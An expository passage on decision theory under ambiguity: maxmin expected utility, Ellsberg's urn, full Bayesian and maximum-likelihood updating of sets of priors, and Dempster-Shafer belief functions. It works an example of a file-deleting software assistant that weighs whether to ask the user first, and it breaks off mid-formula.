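# Full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and Dempster-Shafer rules for updating a set of priors

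## Sets of priors and why updating them needs a rule

In Bayesian decision theory, a person facing an uncertain choice assigns a probability to every way the world might be and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. The prior is the person's probability distribution before any evidence arrives. When evidence arrives, the person updates the prior by Bayes' rule, which sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

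Sometimes a person knows too little to settle on one prior. Economists and statisticians have studied decision makers who instead hold a set of priors and judge each option by the lowest average payoff that any prior in the set gives it. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys this and other models of beliefs that no single prior can express. A set of priors is enough to make a choice now, but it leaves open how the set should change when the person learns something. Several updating rules exist, and in some problems they recommend different choices even when the priors and evidence are the same.

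### Ellsberg's urn

The usual argument for sets of priors comes from a thought experiment in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, so red has probability 1/3. The probability of black, λ, can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − λ. Ellsberg offered four bets, each with a prize of $100.

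| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance over all λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | black | λ | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single value of λ can justify both choices. Preferring red to black implies that λ is below 1/3, and preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow implies that 1 − λ is below 2/3, so λ is above 1/3.

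Ellsberg's evidence was informal, consisting of answers to hypothetical questions, many of them from prominent economists and statisticians. Some people's choices always fit a single prior, and a minority chose II and III. More tellingly, when Ellsberg explained the conflict to people who had chosen I and IV and let them reconsider, a number of them kept their choices, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice those answers violate. Ellsberg concluded that these people were responding to a quality of their information that he called ambiguity, which depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and how far its sources agree.

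### Maxmin expected utility

An act is a list of payoffs, one for each state of the world. In the urn the states are the three colours, and bet II is the act that pays $100 if the ball is black and nothing otherwise. Utility measures how much a payoff is worth to the person; set the utility of $100 at 1 and of $0 at 0, so that the expected utility of each bet equals its chance of winning. Let C be the set of priors, which is closed and convex (it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members). Maxmin expected utility gives an act f the value

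V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

For the urn, C contains every distribution (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), and the last column of the table lists the values. Red has value 1/3 and black 0, while black-or-yellow has value 2/3 and red-or-yellow 1/3, so the criterion produces the common pattern. It cannot produce the minority's pattern, because ranking II above I and III above IV would require every λ in the set to be both above and below 1/3.

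The criterion takes the worst case over probabilities, not over payoffs. All four bets have the same worst payoff, $0, and the same best payoff, $100, so a person who looked only at those two payoffs would be indifferent among them. The set of priors lets the person use the one known fact about the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proved that a person's preferences meet certain conditions exactly when the criterion represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex set C of priors. Most of these conditions also appear in ordinary expected utility theory. The person can rank any two acts, ranks them transitively and without jumps, and never prefers an act that is worse in every state. Two other conditions distinguish the criterion from expected utility.

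Certainty independence replaces the usual independence axiom. It requires that a person who prefers f to g must still prefer f when a lottery mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a constant act, one that pays the same in every state. The usual axiom requires this for mixtures with any act, which ignores hedging. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. If a fair coin decides which bet to hold, the chance of winning is λ/2 + (2/3 − λ)/2 = 1/3 whatever the unknown proportion λ is, so the mixture is worth more than either bet alone.

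Uncertainty aversion, the companion condition, requires that if a person is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as f. If the person is not indifferent among all acts, the preferences also determine C uniquely. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of C. It may be a personal belief too imprecise to narrow down to one distribution, or the list of distributions that a statistician considers possible. Under the second reading, the criterion is the minimax rule that Abraham Wald had proposed for statistical decisions.

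### Lower probabilities and capacities

A set of priors gives each event a range of probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any prior in C gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In the urn, black and yellow each have lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3, while "black or yellow" has probability exactly 2/3. Lower probabilities therefore need not add up, since those of black and yellow sum to 0 and that of "black or yellow" is 2/3.

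They are an example of a capacity, a function v that gives the impossible event weight 0 and the certain event weight 1, and never gives an event less weight than one of its parts, but need not be additive. A capacity is convex if, for all events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Convexity expresses caution about combinations of events, since a combined event may have more weight than its parts have in total. The core of a capacity v is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the weight v gives it. For the urn's lower probabilities, the core is the set of distributions with at least 1/3 on red and at least 2/3 on black-or-yellow, which are again the distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ).

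David Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) uses the Choquet integral, which averages payoffs with the non-additive weights of a capacity, and accounts for Ellsberg's urn without a set of priors. When the capacity is convex, its Choquet integral equals the minimum expected utility over the priors in its core, so the theory agrees with maxmin expected utility for that set of priors.

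Gilboa and Schmeidler warn that the lower probabilities of an arbitrary set of priors need not form a convex capacity, and that even when they do, the set may be smaller than their core. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) uses, for another purpose, a set that illustrates the second case. With three states, the set is the triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Its lower probabilities are 0, 0 and 1/3 for the single states and 1/2 for every pair. The distribution (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) satisfies all of these bounds but lies outside the triangle. So two people can agree on the lower probability of every event and still hold different sets of priors, and someone who starts from the capacity alone cannot know which of the two sets to update.

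### What one prior settles and a set leaves open

Savage's sure-thing principle connects a person's earlier preferences with the choice they face after learning that an event E has happened. Under the principle, if two acts have the same payoffs outside E, their ranking does not depend on what those common payoffs are. Only the payoffs on E can be a reason to prefer one act, because both acts give the same result if E does not happen.

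Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains how this derives a person's preferences after the evidence from their preferences before it. To compare acts f and g given an event E, one replaces their payoffs outside E with those of any third act h and checks which of the two altered acts the person preferred before learning E. By the sure-thing principle, the result is the same for every h.

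For a person with a single prior p, that answer is Bayes' rule. The expected utility of each altered act is a sum over the states in E plus a sum over the states outside E. The outside sums are identical and cancel in the comparison, which leaves

the sum, over s in E, of p(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))].

Dividing by p(E), which is positive, does not change the sign, and it turns each p(s) into p(s)/p(E), the probability of s given E. The person's earlier ranking of the altered acts therefore matches the ranking of f and g under Bayes' rule. Any other revised distribution would reverse the person's earlier ranking of some pair of acts, so a person with one prior who keeps those rankings has to update by Bayes' rule.

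With a set of priors, the cancellation fails because the worst prior for an altered act can depend on the payoff outside E. Ellsberg's urn is an example. Let E be the event that the ball is not yellow, and let both bets have utility z, between 0 and 1, if the ball is yellow.

- The bet on red has expected utility 1/3 + (2/3 − λ)z. This is lowest when λ = 2/3, where it equals 1/3.
- The bet on black has expected utility λ + (2/3 − λ)z. This is lowest when λ = 0, where it equals 2z/3.

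Red is better when z is below 1/2, and black is better when z is above 1/2. Bets I and II are the case z = 0, and bets III and IV are the case z = 1, so this switch is the reversal that Ellsberg found. Now someone looks at the ball, announces that it is not yellow, and offers a choice between betting on red and betting on black. The person's earlier preferences support either choice, depending on a payoff for yellow that nobody can receive any more. One solution is to specify which payoff outside E counts, and Pires describes how Gilboa and Schmeidler did this in later work. But the ranking depends on the payoff chosen, so choosing one amounts to choosing an updating rule.

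### Selecting priors, then applying Bayes' rule

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a saver, Kate, who consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. Their forecasts give these outcomes probabilities of (7/12, 1/3, 1/12), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/12, 1/3, 7/12). Kate's set of priors consists of these forecasts and all their mixtures. Then unemployment rises, and she learns that the economy is not growing. The first expert had given that event a probability of 5/12, the second 5/6 and the third 11/12. Kate must decide whether to keep listening to the first expert.

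Cheng separates two steps in her problem. Kate may use the evidence to judge the priors themselves and discard those that now look implausible, and she then applies Bayes' rule to each prior she has kept. The best-known rules differ in the first step:

- Full Bayesian updating: apply Bayes' rule to every prior that gave the evidence positive probability.
- Maximum-likelihood updating: keep only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability, and apply Bayes' rule to those.

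After updating by Bayes' rule, the probability of a shrinking economy is 1/5 under the first two forecasts and 7/11 under the third. If Kate updates every prior, she is left with the whole range from 1/5 to 7/11. If she keeps only the prior that gave the observed event the highest probability, she is left with 7/11 and no ambiguity, even though the second expert had also thought that event very probable.

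Dempster-Shafer conditioning starts from a belief function, a kind of convex capacity that spreads a total mass of 1 over sets of states instead of single states. Conditioning on an event moves each piece of mass to the part of its set inside the event, drops the mass of sets entirely outside it, and rescales the rest to total 1. The rule's definition uses no priors, but it gives the same result as maximum-likelihood updating when a convex capacity and its core represent the same preferences.

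### A file-deleting assistant

The urn is convenient because a single unknown number, λ, describes the whole set. A second example has more parts and a practical choice at the end. A user with a cluttered disk has a software assistant, and the assistant has three hypotheses about what the user wants:

- h1: the user wants all the old files gone.
- h2: the user wants only the duplicates gone.
- h3: the user wants the archive kept.

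The assistant's best guess is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but its designers do not fully trust that guess. They give the assistant the set of all priors of the form

0.8 × (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) + 0.2 × Q,

where Q may be any distribution over the three hypotheses. This is an ε-contamination model, here with ε = 0.2, a form that Kovach describes as common in applied work. Putting all of Q on one hypothesis at a time gives the corners of the set: (0.6, 0.24, 0.16), (0.4, 0.44, 0.16) and (0.4, 0.24, 0.36). The probability of h3, for example, runs from 0.16 to 0.36.

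The assistant can delete everything or ask first. Asking has utility 5 whatever the user wants. Deleting has utility 10 under h1, 2 under h2 and −60 under h3, since a lost archive is far worse than a cluttered disk. Before any evidence, deleting has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 60 = −6.4 under the best guess, and −17.12 under the worst corner, (0.4, 0.24, 0.36). Both are below 5, so the assistant should ask under either criterion.

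Then the user deletes a folder without opening it. The example assumes that a user does this with probability 0.8 under h1, 0.4 under h2 and 0.1 under h3. These numbers come from the human model, which gives the probability of each observed action under each hypothesis about what the user values. The designers treat the human model as known, so only the probabilities of the hypotheses are ambiguous.

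For an assistant with only the best guess, Bayes' rule gives one answer. The deletion had probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54. Dividing each term by 0.54 gives revised probabilities of about 0.741, 0.222 and 0.037. Deleting everything is now worth

0.741 × 10 + 0.222 × 2 − 0.037 × 60 ≈ 5.63,

which beats the 5 for asking. The margin is thin, and it depends on a probability of less than 4 per cent for the hypothesis under which deletion is a disaster.

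Over the three hypotheses, the assistant's set is the core of its lower probabilities, which are convex, as in the urn. But the evidence concerns an action, so each full state pairs a hypothesis with whether the user deletes the folder unread, which gives six states. Over these states the set is smaller than the core, because the human model fixes the odds of the action under each hypothesis (exactly 4 to 1 under h1), and lower bounds on the probabilities of events cannot enforce a fixed ratio.

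The payoff outside E causes the same problem here. Suppose that, before the evidence arrives, the assistant compares two plans for what to do if the user deletes the folder unread: delete everything, or ask. Both plans pay the same amount c if the user leaves the folder alone. With c = 0, the worst-case value is 1.23 for deleting and 2.26 for asking, so asking is better. With c = 20, the values are 12.19 and 11.12, so deleting is better. The ranking changes at a c of about 12.3, even though c can no longer be paid once the user has deleted the folder.

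## Updating every prior: the full Bayesian rule and Pires's axiom

Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior, so after an event E the set C becomes

C/E = { p(· | E) : p in C and p(E) > 0 },

and an act is now worth its lowest expected utility over C/E. Payoffs outside E play no part, so the assistant does not need to choose a value for c, the payoff it would have received if the user had left the folder alone. A prior that gave E probability zero drops out, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Every other prior stays, however improbable it made the evidence.

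### The urn and the assistant

Suppose a person learns that the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is not yellow. A prior that gives black probability λ gives this event probability 1/3 + λ, so Bayes' rule updates its probability of black to λ/(1/3 + λ) and its probability of red to (1/3)/(1/3 + λ). As λ goes from 0 to 2/3, the updated probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3 and that of red falls from 1 to 1/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the person bets on red.

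The range of probabilities for black is the same as before the announcement. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 and can now be anything from 1/3 to 1. It is 1 if the urn holds no black balls, because a ball that isn't yellow must then be red, and 1/3 if the urn holds no yellow balls, because the announcement then adds no information. In some problems, the range of an event's probability widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, which statisticians call dilation.

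The assistant's evidence is that the user deleted a folder without opening it. The table gives the result of Bayes' rule at each corner of the set of priors, where Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis.

| Corner with Q on | Prior | Probability of the unread deletion | After Bayes' rule | Value of deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (all old files gone) | (0.6, 0.24, 0.16) | 0.592 | (0.811, 0.162, 0.027) | 6.81 |
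| h2 (only duplicates gone) | (0.4, 0.44, 0.16) | 0.512 | (0.625, 0.344, 0.031) | 5.06 |
| h3 (archive kept) | (0.4, 0.24, 0.36) | 0.452 | (0.708, 0.212, 0.080) | 2.73 |

No mixture of the corners gives deleting a value below 2.73. Asking is worth 5 in every case, so the assistant asks. With the best guess alone, it valued deleting at 5.63 and would have gone ahead. The evidence from the user's action has still moved the set a long way, raising the worst-case value of deleting from −17.12 to 2.73 and lowering the highest probability of h3 from 0.36 to 0.08.

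### An equation for the updated value

Under each prior p, the part of an act f's expected utility that comes from E is divided by p(E), and the updated value of f is the lowest of these ratios. The divisor varies from prior to prior, but an equation that uses only the original set of priors avoids the division.

Write ∫_E u(f) dp for the sum of f's utilities over the states in E, each weighted by its probability under p. If v is the lowest ratio, then ∫_E u(f) dp is at least p(E) × v under every prior, and equals it under at least one. Moving everything to one side gives

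min over p in C of ∫_E (u(f) − v) dp = 0.

Adding v to both sides gives the same equation in another form:

min over p in C of [ ∫_E u(f) dp + (1 − p(E)) v ] = v.

The left side is now the maxmin value, before any evidence, of a patched act that has the same outcomes as f on E and utility v everywhere else. The updated value of f is the v that makes this maxmin value equal v.

In the urn example, the earlier attempt to compare red and black gave both bets the same payoff z for yellow. Pires's axiom instead uses each bet's own updated value v as its payoff for yellow, so no common z has to be chosen. With v in place of z, the worst-case values are again 1/3 for red and 2v/3 for black. Setting each equal to v gives v = 1/3 for red and v = 0 for black.

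The statistician Peter Walley called the first form the generalized Bayes rule. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, explain it in terms of buying and selling. In Walley's theory, a person's lower expectation for a gamble is the highest price they would pay for it. Buying f for v, with a full refund if E does not happen, yields u(f) − v on E and 0 elsewhere. The rule sets v to the price at which this purchase is only just acceptable. When every prior gives E positive probability, exactly one price solves the equation, and it equals the lowest expectation that Bayes' rule produces across the set.

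The solution v is unique if p(E) has a positive lower bound across the set of priors. Raising v by d lowers ∫_E (u(f) − v) dp by p(E) × d under each prior, so the minimum over the set falls steadily as v rises and crosses zero once. A computer can therefore find v by bisection. It tries a value, computes the minimum over the original set, and raises the value if the result is positive or lowers it if negative, halving the interval each time. *Efficient Computation of Updated Lower Expectations for Imprecise Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Chains* (2017) uses this method, known as Lavine's algorithm, to draw conclusions about a hidden process from a series of observations.

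To choose between f and a sure payoff, the assistant only needs to test one value of v, the sure payoff itself. For the choice between deleting and asking, that value is 5. The quantity is then 1.07 at the corner with Q on h1, 0.03 at the corner with Q on h2 and −1.03 at the corner with Q on h3. The minimum is negative, so deleting is worth less than 5. The assistant can ignore the mixtures because, for a fixed v, the quantity is linear in the prior, so its minimum over the set always lies at a corner.

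Cozman's *Algorithms for Conditioning on Events of Zero Lower Probability* describes a way to find v without guessing when a finite list of linear constraints defines the set. Dividing each prior by its own p(E) gives E a total weight of 1 and makes the expected utility given E linear in the rescaled weights. A single linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, then finds the lowest expected utility. The program leaves out any prior with p(E) = 0, because dividing by zero is undefined.

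### Pires's axiom

Pires used preferences to give a reason for adopting the rule, which its ease of computation does not provide. Gilboa and Schmeidler had used a person's initial ranking of acts to derive the ranking after learning an event E, by fixing a payoff outside E. Pires instead takes as given the initial ranking and a ranking for each event E that the person might learn, and asks how these rankings should be related.

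Each of these rankings satisfies the conditions for maxmin expected utility, so for each event E the person takes the worst case over a closed, convex set C_E of distributions. Consequentialism also makes a choice given E independent of the payoffs outside E. A condition of shared tastes keeps the ranking of known lotteries the same before and after the evidence, so one utility function u applies throughout. A person could satisfy all these conditions with a C_E that bears no relation to the original set C.

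Pires's axiom A9 connects a person's preferences before and after learning an event E. If the person would be indifferent between an act f and a constant act y on learning E, then before learning anything they must be indifferent between y and the act that gives f on E and y elsewhere.

The axiom is reasonable because the payoff y outside E is exactly what f is worth on E at the worst prior. Shifting probability between E and the rest then changes nothing, so only the relative weights of the states inside E matter, and the person uses those same weights after learning E. Pires points out that the axiom does not follow merely from the person getting something as good as y whether or not E happens. Under ambiguity, a combination of two acts can be worth more than either part, as the mixture of bets on black and yellow was in Ellsberg's urn.

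The axiom also settles the earlier puzzle about c, whose value decided whether the assistant ranked the plan to delete above the plan to ask. Asking is a constant act with utility 5, so A9 applies to the comparison with c = 5. The plan to delete is then worth 3.97 in the worst case and the plan to ask is worth 5, which agrees with the choice to ask after the evidence.

### Why the axiom singles out the rule

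Pires proved that when every prior in C gives E positive probability, A9 holds exactly when C_E = C/E. The proof has three steps.

Suppose first that the person does update every prior, and that y is as good as f given E. Then u(y) is the lowest expected utility of f over C/E. Under any prior p, the act "f on E, y elsewhere" has expected utility

p(E) × (expected utility of f given E under p) + (1 − p(E)) × u(y).

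The expected utility of f given E is at least u(y) under every prior in C, so the sum is also at least u(y). The sum equals u(y) under the prior whose update gives f its lowest expected utility. The sum's minimum over C is therefore u(y), and A9 holds.

For the converse, suppose that A9 holds but C_E is missing some updated prior p′. C_E is closed and convex, so a flat surface separates it from p′, which means that some act f has strictly lower expected utility under p′ than under every member of C_E. Let y be the constant act that is as good as f given E, so that u(y) is the minimum expected utility of f over C_E. Under the original prior that was updated to p′, the expected utility of "f on E, y elsewhere" is a weighted average of u(y) and f's expected utility under p′, which is below u(y). The act's minimum expected utility over the original priors is therefore also below u(y), so the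 person would strictly prefer y before the evidence, which contradicts A9. So C_E contains every updated prior.

It remains to show that C_E contains nothing else. Suppose it contains a distribution p″ that is not the update of any prior in C. The same separation argument, now with C/E on the other side, gives an act f whose expected utility is lower under p″ than under every updated prior. If y is the constant that matches f given E, then u(y) is no higher than f's expected utility under p″, so it is lower than f's expected utility under every updated prior. Every original prior then gives "f on E, y elsewhere" an expected utility above u(y), so the person strictly prefers it to y before learning E, which again contradicts A9.

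This last step requires p(E) > 0 for every prior in the set. If some prior has p(E) = 0, the patched act has expected utility u(y) under that prior, because only its payoff outside E counts. The minimum over the set is then u(y), and there is no contradiction.

A9 restricts comparisons between an uncertain act and a sure thing, but not between two uncertain acts. In the urn example, the person prefers bet IV to bet III before the announcement. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so this preference amounts to planning to bet on black rather than red if it is not. After the announcement, the person bets on red. For this reason, Augustin warns in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that updating prior by prior can lead to decisions that were not optimal before the evidence.

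Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, give a version of the result that suits the assistant better, because the evidence is a signal from a source and need not be an event about what matters to the person. The person does not know which of several sources sent the signal. Under their axiom Total Information Agreement, if the act "f when this signal arrives, x otherwise" is at least as good as the constant x for every possible source, then the person must find f at least as good as x after the signal. Under Default to Certainty, the person must choose x if x is better than that act for even one source. Both axioms hold exactly when the person updates every prior with every source and takes the worst case over all the results and their mixtures.

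The assistant's only source is the human model. Deleting everything if the folder is removed, with utility 5 otherwise, is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 under h1. The same calculation gives 3.8 under h2 and −1.5 under h3. The worst case over the original priors is 3.97, as before, and the assistant can find it without listing the six combinations of hypothesis and action.

Other axioms lead to the rule less directly. Bas van Fraassen had shown that Bayes' rule is the only way to update a single probability distribution if the evidence must get probability 1 after the update and the result must not depend on how finely one describes the possible worlds. Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, applied the same two requirements to sets and found at least seven update rules that satisfy both, including maximum-likelihood updating and a rule that ignores the original set.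 They needed seven postulates to single out full Bayesian updating, and they call these less compelling than van Fraassen's.

Much of the dispute is over one of the seven postulates, which requires that updating a set give the same result as updating each member separately and pooling the answers. This rules out maximum-likelihood updating, which judges each prior by how well the others predicted the evidence. Someone who thinks priors should be compared in this way will reject the postulate, so the derivation gives them no independent reason to accept the full Bayesian rule.

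### Evidence that some priors had excluded

Suppose that half of the black balls in Ellsberg's urn carry a dot, however many black balls there are, and that someone announces that the drawn ball is black. After the announcement, every prior with λ above 0 assigns probability 1/2 to a dot. The prior with λ = 0 assigns probability 0 to black, so it cannot be updated by Bayes' rule.

For a bet on the dot, the generalized Bayes equation becomes

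min over λ of λ × (1/2 − v) = 0,

and every v up to 1/2 solves it, because the prior with λ = 0 makes the minimum zero. Walley's theory allows two responses. Natural extension takes the most cautious answer consistent with the original set, under which the probability of a dot could be anything from 0 to 1. Regular extension takes the largest solution, 1/2, which is also the result of discarding the prior with λ = 0 and updating the others. De Cooman and Zaffalon think regular extension the right choice if the set is a list of candidates for one true distribution. The example supports them. A set that starts at λ = 0.001 gives exactly 1/2 under either method, and it would be odd for the addition of λ = 0, which the announcement refutes, to leave the person completely ignorant about the dot.

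A9 does not distinguish between the two. It requires only that C_E contain every updated prior, here the single probability 1/2, so any larger closed, convex set of probabilities for the dot also satisfies it. Pires concludes that in such cases the ranking before the evidence does not determine the ranking after it, and that one has to specify the later ranking separately. The definition of C/E at the start of the section amounts to regular extension.

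### What lower probabilities lose

When the set of priors is the core of a belief function, the lower probability of an event A after full Bayesian updating has a simple formula. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, a paper they first presented in 1990, proved it in the form

Bel(A | E) = Bel(A and E) / [ Bel(A and E) + Pl(E without A) ].

Bel is the belief function, which equals the lower probability, and Pl is the upper probability, 1 minus the belief in the opposite event. The conditional probability of A given E is x/(x + y), where x is the probability that both A and E occur and y is the probability that E occurs without A. This ratio is lowest when x is as small and y as large as possible. For a core of a convex capacity, one prior achieves both at once, so the formula can use both bounds. In the urn, black given "not yellow" has lower probability 0/(0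 + 1/3) = 0. The formula for the upper probability swaps Bel and Pl and gives (2/3)/(2/3 + 1/3) = 2/3, so the interval is the same as before.

Fagin and Halpern also proved that the updated function is again a belief function, which they regard as their main technical result. The formula appears in several earlier works, including Arthur Dempster's 1967 paper, which also contains the different conditioning rule now named after him.

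Jaffray (1992), in *Bayesian updating and belief functions*, showed that storing only the lower probabilities is usually not enough to recover the set after updating. Even if the original set contains every distribution that respects its lower probabilities, the updated set generally does not contain every distribution that respects its own, unless the belief function meets strict further conditions.

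Horie (2007), in *Reexamination on Updating Choquet Beliefs*, gives an example with six states and a convex capacity, where the weight of an event is the square of the number of states in it, divided by 36. When a person learns that one of the states s1, s2 and s3 has occurred, the full Bayesian formula gives each of these states a lower probability of 1/21 and each pair of them 4/15.

One prior reaches the lower bound of 1/21 for s1 and another reaches the lower bound of 4/15 for the pair s1 and s2, but no prior reaches both, because the first requires a prior that gave the evidence probability 21/36 and the second requires one that gave it 15/36. An act that pays 1 in s1, 0.05 in s2 and nothing in s3 has a lowest expected utility of 0.069 over the updated priors, but only 0.059 over all distributions that respect the updated lower probabilities. The second figure is lower because that larger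 set includes combinations of the bounds that no prior supports.

Horie used the example to correct an earlier result by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, who had tried to characterize the formula for capacities by a condition close to Pires's A9. Horie showed that the condition holds only for acts that take at most two values on E, that is, acts whose worth depends on the probability of a single event.

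The loss also matters when evidence arrives in steps. Updating the full set of priors on E and then on F gives the same result as updating on both together. Grove and Halpern note that the rule for belief functions lacks this property. In Horie's example, suppose the person next learns that the state is s1 or s2. Updating the original priors on all the evidence at once gives s1 a lower probability of 1/12, about 0.083. Applying the formula twice, with only the lower probabilities carried over from the first step, gives 5/82, about 0.061.

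The same thing happens to the assistant's set. Before the evidence, the lower probabilities of the three hypotheses determined the set. Afterwards, the distribution (0.625, 0.295, 0.080) satisfies the new bounds, but it combines the lowest probability of h1 with the highest probability of h3, and no updated prior has both. An assistant that kept only the bounds would value deleting at 2.06 instead of 2.73. It would ask either way, but with a sure alternative worth 2.5, the two values would lead to different actions.

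Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009) showed in *Neo-additive capacities and updating* that the updated capacity still describes the updated priors exactly if and only if the capacity is a convex member of a family that includes ε-contamination. The assistant's priors over the three hypotheses are an ε-contamination. But its evidence is an action whose probability depends on the hypothesis, so the set of priors over the six combinations of hypothesis and action is not an ε-contamination.

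Some theorists accept the loss. Cheng (2021), in *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs*, observes that a person's preferences may fit Schmeidler's capacity model before the evidence but not after the person updates every prior. Anyone who thinks that preferences should obey the same axioms before and after can use the larger set that the formula implies, but this adds caution that comes from the representation rather than the priors.

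### Priors that predicted badly

Pires concedes that the rule may seem extreme, because the person keeps using priors that gave the observed event a very small probability. Pires argues that someone who judges acts by their worst case is likely to be conservative in general, and would not reject a prior without being sure that it is false. An improbable event can happen under a true distribution, so a poor prediction alone does not prove a prior false.

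The argument is strongest when the priors are candidates for a true distribution and wrongly excluding one would have serious consequences. It is weaker when evidence has accumulated, because the rule keeps every prior that gave the evidence a positive probability, whether one in a billion or nine in ten, and drops only those that gave it zero. Statisticians routinely use such differences in likelihood to compare hypotheses, but the rule does not use them to determine which priors to keep.

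In both running examples, the prior that gave the observed event the lowest probability determines the answer. In the urn, the zero for black comes from the prior with no black balls, which gave "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, while the prior with no yellow balls made it certain. The assistant asks because of the corner with Q on h3, which gave the unread deletion a probability of 0.452. The highest probability was 0.592, so the objection has little force in this example. The assistant would also ask under a rule that dropped only the priors that gave the deletion less than half the highest probability, because all three corners would remain.

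The assistant can still learn while keeping every prior, because it updates each one on the evidence. If the user deletes a second folder unread, and the two deletions are independent given what the user wants, the lowest value of deleting everything rises to 7.94 and the assistant goes ahead. This works because every prior in the set initially gave h1 a substantial probability. If the set also contained a prior that gave h3 probability 1, Bayes' rule would leave that probability at 1 after any number of unread deletions, and the lowest value of deleting everything would stay at −60. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show more generally that someone who starts from complete ignorance and uses the full Bayesian rule cannot learn from the data, however strong they are.

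## Conditioning belief functions: the Dempster-Shafer rule

Unlike full Bayesian updating, Dempster-Shafer conditioning lets a person who starts from complete ignorance learn from evidence. Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s for statistical inference. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls extending it to ordinary evidence, such as testimony, in a 1973 dissertation and a 1976 book. In the dissertation, Shafer replaced Dempster's "lower probability" with "degree of belief" to keep the word "probability" for objective chances.

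### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of possibilities a share of a person's belief, and the shares add up to 1. The share on a set supports the claim that the truth lies somewhere in that set, without favouring any part of it. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) gives the example of a witness who testifies that a murderer is a man, and whose testimony the listener considers reliable to degree 0.7. The listener puts mass 0.7 on the set of male suspects and 0.3 on the set of all suspects, because unreliable testimony rules no one out. A Bayesian who had thought men and women equally likely would add half of the remaining 0.3, giving a probability of 0.85 that the killer is a man. Smets leaves out the extra 0.15 because it would be relevant only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that is half male.

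Two sums summarize the support for an event A:

- Bel(A), the belief in A, is the total mass on non-empty sets that lie inside A.
- Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the total mass on sets that overlap A.

These sums equal the lower and upper probabilities of A over the core. Ellsberg's urn has mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. No mass lies inside {black}, so black has belief 0, and its plausibility is 2/3. A person who knows nothing puts mass 1 on the set of all possibilities.

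### Combining two bodies of evidence

Suppose the suspects are Phil, Tom and Mary, and a second witness, reliable to degree 0.5, names Mary. Dempster's rule of combination pairs each set from one witness with each set from the other and assigns the product of their masses to their intersection.

| | Mary (0.5) | Anyone (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Phil or Tom (0.7) | nobody, 0.35 | Phil or Tom, 0.35 |
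| Anyone (0.3) | Mary, 0.15 | anyone, 0.15 |

The two testimonies cannot both be right, so the rule drops the 0.35 on the empty set and divides the other masses by 0.65. The result is 0.54 on Phil or Tom, 0.23 on Mary and 0.23 on anyone. In symbols, for a non-empty set S,

m(S) = [the sum of m₁(S₁) × m₂(S₂) over all pairs whose common part is S] / (1 − K),

where K is the total product mass on pairs with nothing in common. If two witnesses agree, nothing conflicts, and the rule reduces to one that George Hooper published in 1699. The belief in their shared claim is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), one minus the probability that both witnesses are unreliable.

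Lotfi Zadeh pointed out a well-known drawback of rescaling. Suppose one witness assigns 0.99 to Phil's guilt and 0.01 to Tom's, while another assigns 0.99 to Mary's and 0.01 to Tom's. The rule then makes Tom certainly guilty, although both witnesses thought him almost certainly innocent. Multiplying the two statements as independent evidence under Bayes' rule gives the same answer, so the fault may lie in trusting both witnesses fully. Smets does not rescale, and interprets the mass on the empty set, here 0.9999, as the amount of conflict between the sources.

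### Conditioning on an event

A person who learns for certain that E happened has evidence with mass 1 on E. The Dempster-Shafer rule combines this evidence with earlier beliefs by moving each set's mass to the part of the set inside E, then dividing the surviving mass by Pl(E). In the murder case, if Phil turns out to have an alibi, the 0.7 on "Phil or Tom" moves to Tom. Smets named his version of the theory, the transferable belief model, after this movement of mass.

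A set contributes to the plausibility of A after conditioning if it overlaps "A and E", so

Pl(A | E) = Pl(A and E) / Pl(E) = sup p(A and E) / sup p(E),

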